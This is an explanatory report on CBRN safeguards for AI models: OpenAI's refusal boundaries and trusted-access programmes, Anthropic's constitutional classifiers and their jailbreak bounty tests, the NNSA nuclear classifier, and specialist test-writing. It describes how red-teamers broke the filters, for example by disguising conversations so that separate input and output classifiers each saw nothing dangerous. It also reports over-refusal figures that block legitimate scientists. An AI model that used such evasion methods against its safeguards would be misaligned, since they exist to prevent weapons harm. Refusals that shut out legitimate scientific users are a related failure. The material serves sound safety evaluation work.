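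OpenAI also trained Astra with a second, more cautious boundary, which it can switch on in high-risk situations so that the model gives limited answers to a wider range of dual-use questions. The company intends this for people who look dangerous, but an automated system may mistake a virologist who asks about viruses all day for one of them. OpenAI acknowledges that acting against whole accounts is a "coarse tool" and that its systems may flag valuable defensive work. In some cases it prompts the user to apply for trusted access.

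Trusted access means that OpenAI checks who is asking and then allows more. Its Trusted Access for Biology Research programme lets approved organisations get dual-use answers from the ordinary models. The company also offers GPT-Rosalind, a separate version for biology and drug development, to customers including Amgen and Moderna. The ban on help with biological weapons still applies under both arrangements.

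The latest version of GPT-Rosalind shows how refusals can reduce the share of questions a model answers correctly. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), GPT-Rosalind-6 is the same trained model as GPT-6 Astra, with no additional training. OpenAI changed only when the model refuses and who may use it. On a set of questions about biological risk, Astra refused 29.2% and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%. Counting refusals as failures, the share of correct answers was 63.3% for Astra and 78.3% for GPT-Rosalind-6.

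So the public version refuses many questions that the model can answer. Some of these refusals are intentional, since OpenAI wrote the questions with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to cover practical knowledge at each stage of creating a biological threat. But OpenAI is willing to give a drug company many of the same answers, which suggests it sees legitimate uses for them. The previous GPT-Rosalind refused only 1.8% of the questions, so approved customers who upgrade will also get more refusals.

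To get access, an organisation must show a legitimate life-sciences mission, a believable use for the model and proper control over who uses it. OpenAI also verifies businesses and checks that they comply with its rules. Customers must have a qualified person review the model's results before relying on them for experiments, publications or important decisions. Government bodies have a separate route for approved work on biosecurity, health preparedness and biodefence. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes an expansion in May 2026 to approved developers and US government partners.

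Universities have less money to spend on GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialized model for biologists, than drug companies do, so OpenAI has also started an academic plan. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *OpenAI бесплатно предоставит биологам доступ к специализированной модели GPT-Rosalind* (2026) that approved laboratories can get up to 30 free accounts for up to a year. The price after that could matter a great deal to a small laboratory that has built its work around the model.

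These programmes grant access based on who is asking rather than what they ask. This makes sense because a model often can't distinguish a vaccine researcher from an attacker by their words alone, and an institution's records can help. It also means OpenAI decides which institutions count as legitimate. People without an institution to vouch for them, such as a retired toxicologist or a student at a college without an agreement, get only the public model regardless of their expertise.

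Chemists are in a more awkward position than biologists. The monitors restrict both fields under the same system, but the main way around those restrictions is named for biology. GPT-Rosalind helps with medicinal chemistry, but OpenAI designed the eligibility rules around life-sciences organisations. An industrial chemist who wants to make a pesticide plant safer may have questions close to chemical weapons and no obvious programme to apply to.

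## A chemical weapons filter trained from written rules

OpenAI keeps its detailed policies on chemistry private, so outsiders cannot trace how one of its rules leads to a blocked answer. Anthropic has published much more about its filter, including a complete set of example rules for chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company turned such a list, the "constitution" of the title, into classifiers that monitor a conversation and cut it off when it becomes dangerous.

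The researchers designed the filter mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that work on nearly every forbidden question. Like OpenAI, they assume that an attacker would need help with many steps. They also assume that the attacker has no scientific training and can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

### From two rules to a blocked answer

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's announcement of the method, illustrates it with a harmless pair of rules: Claude may give recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. (Mustard gas contains no mustard. It is a blistering agent from the First World War that got its name from its smell.)

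The researchers had a version of Claude write practice conversations from the rules. They chose one that Anthropic had not trained to refuse, because the ordinary version would have declined much of the work. For the rule on what is permitted, it might invent a cook who wants a milder wholegrain mustard, and for the rule on what is forbidden, a stranger who asks how to make mustard gas. It also wrote answers, some harmless and some harmful, and another model removed any refusals. The researchers knew which rule each conversation came from, so nobody had to sort them by hand.

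Software then creates more examples by translating the existing ones, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. These changes don't affect what an example asks for or whether it breaks the rules. A request for mustard gas, for instance, still breaks them in French. The researchers add ordinary questions collected from contractors so that the classifiers are also trained on plenty of harmless text.

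They use all this to train two classifiers, both adapted from language models. The input classifier reads the user's message. The output classifier reads Claude's answer as Claude writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the finished answer will be harmful. As training goes on, the researchers increasingly score this classifier on its highest estimate so far instead of its current one. This matches real use, where harmless words at the end of an answer can't undo a block in the middle.

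The system blocks the conversation when an estimate passes a threshold. To set the thresholds, the researchers tried many combinations, discarded any that caused too many extra refusals, and picked the remaining combination that caught the most jailbreaks. The limit on extra refusals was, for example, half a percentage point on longer conversations from a public collection of chatbot logs.

The output classifier can stop an answer midway, but sometimes only after it has let harmful content through. In the researchers' check of 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, this happened in 1.17% of attempts.

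### Where the chemistry comes in

It doesn't take a chemist to distinguish mustard the condiment from mustard gas, but nitrogen mustards are harder to classify. They are chemical relatives of mustard gas, and one of them, chlormethine, is a cancer drug that doctors have used since the 1940s and still prescribe as a gel for a type of skin lymphoma.

The forbidden half of the published rules covers obtaining, producing, formulating or delivering any "Schedule 1" chemical, meaning those the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most strictly. Schedule 1 includes mustard gas, the best-known nerve agents and chlormethine, which is also a drug used as a gel. Read literally, the rule forbids a pharmacist's question about how to prepare the gel, but the permitted half allows explanations of the chemistry behind common medicines. A chemist who knew the drug would add an exception. Without one, how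 the classifier treats the pharmacist depends on which practice conversations the model happened to write.

Chlorine raises the opposite problem because the treaty's schedules omit it. Rules based only on the schedules would not cover its use as a weapon, but simply adding chlorine to the list would block waterworks engineers.

The permitted half of the rules lists about 40 kinds of ordinary chemistry, from soap-making to wastewater treatment. It also includes innocent activities described in words similar to those on the forbidden list, such as purifying natural gas, scaling up agriculture and getting into a college laboratory. These examples presumably teach the classifier that words like "purify" and "scale up" are not warning signs by themselves.

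Sharma and colleagues tested leaving the permitted half's practice conversations out of the training. With the rate of false positives held constant, the classifiers caught far fewer jailbreaks. Including the permitted half improved their robustness by more than 40%. Without it, a classifier is more likely to flag harmless questions, such as ones about soap. Its owners then have to set a higher threshold to avoid false alarms, which lets more real attacks pass.

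The permitted list even includes other crimes, such as building a bomb, because this filter covers only chemical weapons and other safeguards cover the rest. An explosives filter would need its own two lists, written by someone who knows that field's equivalents of chlormethine.

The filter's false alarms mostly affect people who ask about chemistry. When the researchers ran it on harmless exam questions, it wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general test with a lot of school and college material. On GPQA, which has graduate-level questions, it flagged 26%. They also collected 1,000 chemistry conversations between people and chatbots. Claude by itself refused 3.6% of them, and the filter blocked another 3.4%. At that rate, someone who asks 30 chemistry questions a day would get about one extra block daily.

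Besides writing better rules, developers can reduce errors by using a larger classifier. When the researchers did this and kept the catch rate the same, the errors on both sets of exam questions generally fell. Some of the mistakes evidently happened because the classifier was too weak to follow graduate chemistry, whatever its rules.

### The first tests

The best-known results in the 2025 paper come from two different systems, and readers can easily make the mistake of crediting one filter with the strengths of both.

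Human testers attacked only the prototype, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic recruited them through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying outsiders to find security flaws. It invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got the prototype to answer all ten forbidden questions. The researchers estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours trying, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417, and nobody succeeded. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it far too strict to use, and it may have resisted attack partly because it blocked so much.

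The improved version covered only chemical weapons and had a much longer list of permitted topics. Its test used 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts instead of human attackers. 86% of the prompts worked on Claude without the filter, and 4.4% worked with it. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. These are good figures, but unlike human attackers, a fixed set of prompts can't adapt to a defence.

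For each forbidden question, the researchers had a model without safeguards write answers and software turn them into a checklist. Another model marked the testers' results against the checklist, and an answer counted as a success if it earned at least half of the unguarded model's score. Testers found that very long answers did well because they mentioned so many technical details. The researchers believe that many of these answers were much less useful than their scores implied, and they acknowledge that the checklists had trouble separating general knowledge from practical help. A weapons chemist could have made that distinction better.

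Sharma and colleagues also tried to estimate what the filter means for an attacker, using a deliberately simple calculation. Suppose that a weapon takes a number of steps and every one has to succeed. With an unguarded model, the attacker completes each step 95% of the time. With the filter in place, the attacker gets a full answer 60% of the time and a half-detailed one otherwise, and a half-detailed answer brings success at that step only 50% of the time. The average chance per step is then

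0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%.

The difference compounds over 50 steps, and the researchers estimate that the filter cuts the attacker's chance of finishing all of them by a factor of about 100,000.

Nearly all of that reduction comes from the number of steps. Over three steps, the attacker's chance falls only from about 86% to 46%. For a trained chemist stuck on a single step, it falls from 95% to 77%, which is hardly a barrier. The researchers warn that the steps in a real process vary in difficulty and depend on each other, and that people can often recover from a mistake by asking again. Whether an attacker needs help with 50 steps or three depends on the weapon and the attacker's training, so the estimate can be no more accurate than the chemist's threat model it relies on.

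### The public test of February 2025

Anthropic next invited anyone to attack a filtered version of Claude from 3 to 10 February 2025. It set eight questions, all about chemical weapons. It later offered $10,000 to the first person to get through all eight and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

The filter held for the first five days, but in the last two days four participants got detailed answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

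In all, 13,960 users tried the test and spent more than 10,000 hours on it. The company counts as participants only the 339 who got past at least one question, and they made more than 300,000 attempts over about 3,700 hours. The smaller group's figures are the better measure of skilled effort. About one in 85 of these participants went on to get past the last question.

The test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week, although in normal operation the company could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered the filter and patched the weaknesses they found. The test was harder in one respect, because participants had only a week and a real attacker would have longer.

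The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had asked for a single universal jailbreak, because one that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. He has a point, especially when a chemist needs only one answer. But Anthropic did publish partial results for the prototype, which the headline result of no universal jailbreaks leaves out. Nine of the 113 reports that testers submitted described jailbreaks that got at least half-detailed answers to more than six of the ten questions.

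### The 2026 version

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reported that further testing had exposed a flaw in the design. One classifier read only the question and the other read only the answer, which let an attacker disguise a conversation so that neither half looked dangerous alone.

One of the disguises lowered Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32%. Someone relying on the model for chemical instructions would then get many wrong ones. But the gap between the two scores worried the researchers, because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

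The new filter has a classifier that reads the question and answer together. This caught more attacks but used 50% more compute, so the researchers put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it to pick out suspicious conversations. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a small calculation on the activations that Claude already produces while it writes. The probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% to a second classifier. The system then combines their scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, to decide whether to block. OpenAI's first stage selects conversations by subject, while Anthropic's looks for signs of a jailbreak, so a plain question about a nerve agent antidote should be less likely to trigger Anthropic's.

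The table compares the four designs. A serious failure is an attack that got at least half-detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Running cost, old design = 100 | Serious failures per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
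| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The most convincing result is the reduction in added computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version adds roughly 1%, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 filter. A company is much more likely to keep a safeguard on for every user when the overhead is that low.

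There is weaker evidence that the final version is also the hardest to break. Testers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious failure. At the failure rate of the two-stage design without a probe, they would have found between one and two, so the difference could easily be luck. None of them found a universal jailbreak. Bounty participants had not found one in the two-stage design either, but expert testers outside the bounty did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

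Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system. That comparison uses the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, which came from about 19 conversations. Going by the table, the drop is about a third, from 0.073%, and the final version refuses slightly more than the two designs before it. Cunningham and colleagues note that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers did. This doesn't show in an average over all traffic, because most people never ask Claude about chemistry. The researchers' ideas for future work include writing training conversations that show the classifier exactly where harmless requests end and harmful ones begin.

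Some failures were unrelated to chemistry or the rules. During the prototype's test, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers traced it to a software fault that let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter flagged an answer.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes blocking classifiers for "high-priority non-dual-use chemical weapons content" and monitoring for chemical risks. If the company applies that wording strictly, the pharmacist with a question about chlormethine gel should get an answer. A chemist also has the difficult job of deciding which knowledge has no legitimate use. Anthropic did no dedicated chemical weapons red-teaming for Opus 5, and the automated weapons tests it lists all concern biology. It has since released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological protections.

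### How much of this was the specialists' work

The 2025 paper has more than 40 authors and credits three of them with "domain expertise around harm areas." It does not specify which rules those three wrote or changed. The experiment with the permitted list shows that the rules matter a great deal, but the same team made both versions of the filter. Nobody has published a comparison of rules written by specialists with rules written by other people.

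Specialists may not have made a large difference to the published scores. Much of the permitted list is general knowledge, such as how to make a sandwich, and a careful engineer with a school textbook could have written most of the chemistry. The gains in 2026 came from two engineering ideas, the probe and reading both sides of a conversation. Larger classifiers also made fewer mistakes about chemistry without any change to the rules.

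The scores are also a poor measure of a specialist's contribution, because a jailbreak test can't reveal a dangerous subject that nobody thought to include. They depend on the choice of questions too. In the prototype's test, four reports contained a successful jailbreak for the hardest of the ten questions, while more than 30 did for the easiest. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered, which takes someone who knows how weapons programmes fail.

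A fair experiment would take fairly little work, since software trains the filter automatically once the rules are written. A group of chemical weapons specialists and a group of engineers could each write a set of rules, and the same software could train a filter from each set. Chemists from neither group would then judge what each filter blocked and allowed, including borderline questions about drugs like chlormethine. Anthropic could run this experiment with the staff it is trying to hire.

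The nearest thing to such a test so far comes from biology. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, switches to a less capable model when its safeguards detect a risky question, and users complained that it switched too often. Joseph Perla, a company founder, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly for this reason. Anthropic had told Axios in June that it was starting cautiously. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a revision that reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's own testing. Anthropic expected users to see far fewer switches on everyday questions, such as those about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork.

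A change that large means Anthropic later decided it could do without most of the original interventions. Readers can't tell from it whether biologists drew the line between allowed and blocked questions more accurately or the company accepted more risk, since either would make the filter intervene less often. To distinguish the two, they would need Anthropic to publish how many dangerous questions the filter caught before and after the revision.

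## The nuclear classifier built with the US nuclear weapons agency

A chemist at Anthropic can explain to the engineers why an answer about nerve agents is dangerous, and the engineers can build a test based on that explanation. A former nuclear weapons designer could not help in the same way, because much of what designers know is secret and they cannot share it with a new employer after leaving government. Anthropic therefore went to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

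### Secret from the start

Most government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it, but under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain information about nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, whoever came up with it. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. According to *AI “Born Secret”?*, an analysis by Princeton University researchers Zhang and Henderson, it applies even to a student who works out such information alone. In 1976 a Princeton physics undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed a nuclear bomb from public sources, and the government classified his work.

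It is a crime to pass on or receive Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop someone about to break the law. The best-known attempt came in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. Morland had assembled it from interviews and public material. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it explained certain ideas together for the first time, and a judge blocked publication. Similar material then appeared elsewhere, the government dropped the case, and the magazine printed the article. No appeals court ever ruled on whether the doctrine is constitutional.

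A language model combines facts from many public sources, much as Morland did. Zhang and Henderson see a high chance that a court would hold a developer liable if its model produced Restricted Data in this way. They add that a developer that has publicly warned about weapons risks, as Anthropic has, would find it harder to deny that it had reason to expect harm. Their argument relies heavily on one preliminary order from a trial court, but a company's lawyers are unlikely to want to test it.

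The law also makes testing difficult in practice. To learn whether a model can reveal a weapons secret, someone has to write questions and check the model's answers against the truth, but the answer key would itself be Restricted Data. Even a former weapons designer who only marks an answer as correct confirms the secret to every colleague who sees the mark. A company can lawfully hold such data only with government approval, cleared staff and secure premises, and the engineers who needed the results would also need clearance.

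The government is cautious about putting nuclear weapons data even on its own computers. NNSA (2026) announced only in June that it had set up a cloud system with Amazon Web Services for secret Restricted Data. A spokesperson quoted in FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* called it the first cloud environment with enterprise authorisation for this type of data.

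### A list without the reasons

NNSA staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to find out whether people could misuse it to develop nuclear weapons, and they later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They worked in a top secret computing environment, and Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a leading AI model in one, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

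Anthropic did not publish what NNSA found, and may not know much of it. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that, to protect sensitive information, NNSA gives it "only high-level metrics and guidance". A company can learn from such metrics that its model has become more dangerous, but an engineer can't build a filter from them.

After a year of testing, NNSA therefore wrote Anthropic a list of indicators, which are signs that separate a conversation about developing nuclear weapons from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency kept the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it. The staff could use it much as shopkeepers use a central bank's list of banknote features, which helps them catch most forgeries without knowing how the bank makes the ink. But like the shopkeepers, Anthropic's staff couldn't tell whether anything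 had been left off the list.

A nuclear engineering student might ask Claude why the fuel in a power station can't explode like a bomb. Introductory textbooks answer this, and the indicators should classify the question as nuclear energy. If the student then asks how weapons differ from reactors, and keeps asking, at some point the conversation stops looking like coursework. A physicist without a clearance could make a fair guess at where that point is, but only someone who knows the classified information can tell how close a harmless-sounding question comes to it.

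Anthropic's policy and safeguards staff turned the list into a classifier, much as the company did with its written rules on chemical weapons. Checking whether it worked was difficult because NNSA couldn't share its classified material and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic described this difference between a security agency and a private company as harder to overcome than any technical problem.

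NNSA and Anthropic tested the classifier on synthetic prompts. NNSA supplied some examples, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, some harmful and some benign. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

The method allows an expert with a security clearance to correct an engineer without one, because the expert only has to point out that a prompt is in the wrong category and can keep the reason secret. As with other classifiers, though, the same people's judgements shape both the training and the test, so a subject that NNSA left out would probably be missing from both. Repeating the cycle can also inflate the score if the final test reuses prompts that the team has already made adjustments for. Anthropic does not say in its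 description whether the final test reused such prompts.

### Reading the test results

Anthropic published the results in August 2025. The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, and 96.2% of all its labels were correct. It labelled the other 5.2% of harmful prompts benign. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) first reported that this 5.2% were benign conversations labelled harmful, and was later corrected.

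The three percentages also reveal what the test contained. As there were no false positives, every mistake was a missed harmful prompt. Mistakes made up 3.8% of all the prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, so the harmful share of the test must have been

3.8% ÷ 5.2% = 73%.

An Anthropic spokesperson said there were more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. If there were exactly 300, about 220 would have been harmful and 80 benign, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the harmful ones.

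A test like this measures detection reasonably well because it includes many harmful prompts. If the 220 harmful prompts are treated as a random sample, the true detection rate is probably between 91% and 97%. The overall accuracy is much less informative, because a classifier that labelled everything harmful would have scored 73% on the same test. On real traffic, where almost nothing is harmful, a classifier that labelled everything benign would be right nearly every time but would never detect a harmful prompt.

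The result of zero false alerts needs the most careful interpretation. On the invented service described earlier, with ten harmful conversations in a million, a classifier that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless ones raised about 1,000 false alerts and only a few real ones. In Anthropic's test, a classifier with that same error rate would look almost perfect, with about 208 correct alerts and, most likely, no false ones.

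Eighty benign prompts are too few to detect such an error rate. A classifier that wrongly flags one benign prompt in a thousand would still have about a 92% chance (0.999^80) of getting all 80 right. The table repeats both calculations for other rates.

| True false-positive rate | Chance of no false positives among 80 benign prompts | False alerts per million conversations | Share of alerts that are real |
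|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 10 | 49% |

A test with no false positives is therefore compatible with a classifier that overwhelms its reviewers with false alarms and with one whose alerts are real half the time. At 95% confidence, 80 benign prompts with no false positives rule out only false-positive rates above about 3.7%. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 benign prompts, again with no false positives. A language model could generate that many in an afternoon, but someone at NNSA would have to check them.

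This arithmetic may overstate the number of false alerts, because the classifier's mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly over a million conversations, most of which have nothing to do with nuclear subjects. If the test's benign prompts were all about nuclear subjects, the 3.7% limit applies only to harmless nuclear conversations. Suppose one conversation in a thousand touches on nuclear matters. That makes 1,000 in the million, and even an error rate of 3.7% would produce only 37 false alerts. A false-alert rate of 0.1% over all traffic would mean flagging practically all 1,000.

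The number of false alerts therefore depends heavily on how many people ask about nuclear weapons for ordinary reasons. If a crisis raised the share of nuclear conversations from one in a thousand to one in fifty, the same 3.7% would produce about 740 false alerts.

### When nuclear weapons are in the news

Anthropic was already running the classifier on part of Claude's traffic when it published the test results. Events in the Middle East had drawn attention to nuclear weapons, people were discussing them with Claude, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations as dangerous.

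Anthropic caught the errors with what it calls hierarchical summarisation, in which a second system reviews several flagged conversations together. A single question about how soon a country could build a bomb may look like the start of a weapons project. If dozens of people ask it on the same day and mention the same events, they are almost certainly following the news. With that context, the second system correctly identified the flagged conversations as harmless.

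Anthropic took the lack of false positives as a sign that the classifier would not flag legitimate education, medicine and research. Evidently the synthetic prompts had not prepared it for conversations about current events, even though policy was one of the harmless subjects that NNSA's indicators were supposed to distinguish. People who write harmless nuclear questions when there is little nuclear news tend to think of reactors and radiotherapy.

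Anthropic has not published how many conversations the classifier flagged or how many the summaries cleared. In the invented example, a second step that cleared 99 of every 100 false alerts and kept all the real ones would reduce 1,000 false alerts to ten, about as many as the real ones, leaving a manageable number to review in a day. But the second step could also clear a real alert by mistake, and with only nine or ten to begin with, each such mistake would lose about a tenth of them.

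The evidence from live use that the classifier catches dangerous requests is encouraging but limited. The classifier flagged deliberately worrying prompts from some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who were doing routine tests and did not know it was running. This is better evidence than the synthetic test in one way, because the red-teamers were not trying to produce examples for this classifier. But they still meant their prompts to look harmful, while a real weapons programme would try to make its prompts look harmless. Anthropic did not say how many prompts there were or give an example of a real user whom the classifier caught.

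The classifier can only detect harmful conversations in the traffic it monitors. Anthropic described it in 2025 as an experimental addition that monitored "a percentage of Claude traffic." If it monitored a hypothetical 10% and detected 94.8% of the harmful nuclear conversations in that traffic, it would detect about 9.5% of all such conversations. The company presumably intended to expand it, and its other safeguards covered the rest of the traffic in the meantime.

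### The specialist on Anthropic's side

Even with NNSA's help, the company needs its own nuclear specialist. Somebody has to turn the indicators into software and understand the agency's corrections well enough to fix more than the single prompt each one addresses. Anthropic advertised such a job, *Research Engineer/Scientist, CBRN (Rad/Nuke)*, at a salary of $315,000 to $340,000. That is well above what it offered its chemical weapons policy manager, probably because it wanted a nuclear expert who could also do machine-learning research and write production software.

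The duties include building classifiers that distinguish civilian nuclear programmes from weapons development, and systems that measure how much a model could help with nuclear weapons. The specialist would also make tools that let nuclear security experts set up new tests quickly. These tools suit the arrangement with NNSA particularly well because an engineer can build an empty test and hand it to an expert with a clearance, who can fill in the questions without the engineer ever seeing them.

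Anthropic wanted candidates who knew NNSA's programmes and could work with classified information. It did not list a security clearance as a requirement and offered to sponsor visas, although the US government normally gives clearances only to citizens. Someone without a clearance could still do much of the engineering.

Other duties have little to do with a chatbot. The specialist would train models to detect nuclear material from sensor data, monitor the nuclear fuel cycle for anomalies, look for networks that spread weapons technology and help decide which detection research to fund. Governments do this sort of work, and NNSA has programmes for it. Anthropic may have been planning products for government customers, or it may simply have written a very broad job advertisement. The promise that the work "will directly prevent nuclear proliferation" seems exaggerated, because the job consists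 largely of monitoring chats.

The listing is also hard to reconcile with the Opus 4.6 system card, in which Anthropic said it ran no internal evaluations of nuclear or radiological risk. Perhaps nobody had taken the job by February 2026, or the specialist was building tests for NNSA to run.

Leaving the evaluations to NNSA makes sense for nuclear weapons, but the case is weaker for dirty bombs. The Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rules mainly cover nuclear weapons and the material that goes into them, not the hospital radiation sources that could end up in a dirty bomb. Much of what a tester would need is in the open literature on radiation safety. A radiological specialist at Anthropic could lawfully write and mark a useful test on such devices without waiting for the agency. The company has instead treated the two hazards as one subject and described its classifier only in terms of nuclear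 weapons.

### After the order to stop using Claude

When Axios first reported the testing in November 2024, it was unclear whether such partnerships would survive the change of president. This one did, and NNSA and Anthropic produced the classifier during Donald Trump's second term. The dispute over military use of Claude put the partnership in doubt.

On 27 February 2026 the administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to PBS NewsHour's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). The order covered NNSA. Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that agencies had six months to phase the technology out. Drawing on the *Washington Post*, she wrote that the dispute had reached a crisis over whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a missile in a hypothetical nuclear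 attack.

An NNSA spokesperson told Salem in March that the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology." The six months ran out at the end of August, and neither side appears to have announced how the review ended.

O'Brien and Toropin (2026) report in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* that the formal designation could force other government contractors to give up Claude. This could also cause trouble for the classifier, because contractors run the national laboratories that helped to develop it, and several of those laboratories also work for the military.

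The government has made at least one exception. In May the White House was preparing to let the National Security Agency keep using Claude, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, which cites the *New York Times*. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and is separate from NNSA. The NSA's reason was that Anthropic's Mythos model, unlike rival models, could run on the older chips in the agency's classified networks.

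Anthropic's later system cards weakly suggest that NNSA's testing may have ended, but they don't settle the question. In May, Anthropic summarised its risk assessment of Claude Opus 4.8 under chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misaligned behaviour. The summary of findings for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, likewise covers chemical and biological risks and the risks of a model acting on its own, and does not mention nuclear weapons. But Anthropic had also replaced its "CBRN" capability thresholds with ones for chemical and biological weapons alone, so the omission could equally reflect a change in what the company has to report.

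If the partnership has ended, Anthropic can still run the classifier, because it has the indicators and the software doesn't depend on any government agency using Claude. But NNSA would no longer check the indicators. A newer model may be able to help with something the 2025 indicators didn't cover, and nobody at Anthropic could be expected to notice, since the company went to NNSA because its own staff could not know what to look for. Losing NNSA's tests of each new model would matter more, because in February Anthropic had no nuclear evaluations of its own.

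### Other developers

Anthropic wanted other developers to use the classifier. It promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. No other developer appears to have announced that it uses the classifier or has built a similar one. Companies don't always describe their safeguards, so some may have done either without announcing it.

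Another company could probably reproduce the software easily, but the rest would be harder. Anthropic found working with the agency harder than the engineering, and it offered the partnership as a blueprint for developers to follow together with NNSA. Another company would therefore need the agency's permission to use the indicators and its time to check the results. OpenAI or Google could probably get both. Zhang and Henderson doubt that private conversations with the government will work for smaller developers, and want the government to publish clear thresholds and a regular testing procedure.

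They worry most about models that anyone can download. If people could extract nuclear secrets from such a model, a court might treat the file itself as Restricted Data. A company that runs its own model can at least filter the answers, but a developer can't make people run a classifier alongside a model on their own computers, so NNSA's indicators would be of little use after release. The agency would have to test the model before the developer published it.

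## Specialists' tests and the decision to release a model

NNSA tested Claude with questions that Anthropic's own staff could not read. Google DeepMind has advertised for specialists to write such tests inside the company, which uses the results in deciding whether to release a model. Its job advertisement, *Nuclear Engineer (2 year Fixed Term Contract)*, compares the work to writing exams for students. Applicants needed a doctorate in nuclear engineering, or a doctorate in physics plus experience at NNSA or a weapons laboratory. The pay was $197,000 to $291,000 a year plus a bonus.

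The chemist would be closer to the release decision, briefing executives on test results and "directly influencing deployment 'Go/No-Go' decisions," according to Google DeepMind's *Chemist*. The company wanted a doctorate in synthetic organic chemistry, at least two years of further research and a thorough knowledge of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It offered $166,000 to $244,000 plus a bonus and equity. Applicants from national security jobs could submit classified reports in place of published papers.

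The chemist's contract lasts one year and the nuclear engineer's two. The tests they write have to stay in use for longer, because a company can only compare one model with the next if the test stays the same. By the time a later model is tested, the person who knows why a particular question is hard may have left.

Wilkins (2026) reported in *Google's DeepMind Quietly Hiring Nuclear Physicists* that Google DeepMind was looking for nuclear experts again in October 2026, at salaries of $174,000 to $252,000. The company preferred applicants who could develop "dual use science proxies for weapons topics", so that its tests for nuclear risk would be demonstrably unclassified. A proxy here is an open subject that uses similar physics. The listing mentions radiation hydrodynamics, the study of how very hot, glowing matter flows. Astronomers use it to study stars, and laser scientists use it in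 fusion experiments. Google DeepMind also valued experience at large laser facilities.

Testing a model on the physics of stars is a sensible way round the secrecy law. However, a model could do very well on such a test and still be useless to a weapons programme, and nobody outside government can fully check how well the test predicts a model's usefulness to one.

### How a specialist builds a test

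Specialists begin with the threat model, especially the steps at which attackers usually fail. Google DeepMind wanted its chemist to test whether models could help people past the main bottlenecks in obtaining materials, making an agent and turning it into a weapon. Questions about the easy steps are misleading. Any model can describe what VX does to the body, so a high score on such questions would not show whether the model could help an attacker with the harder steps.

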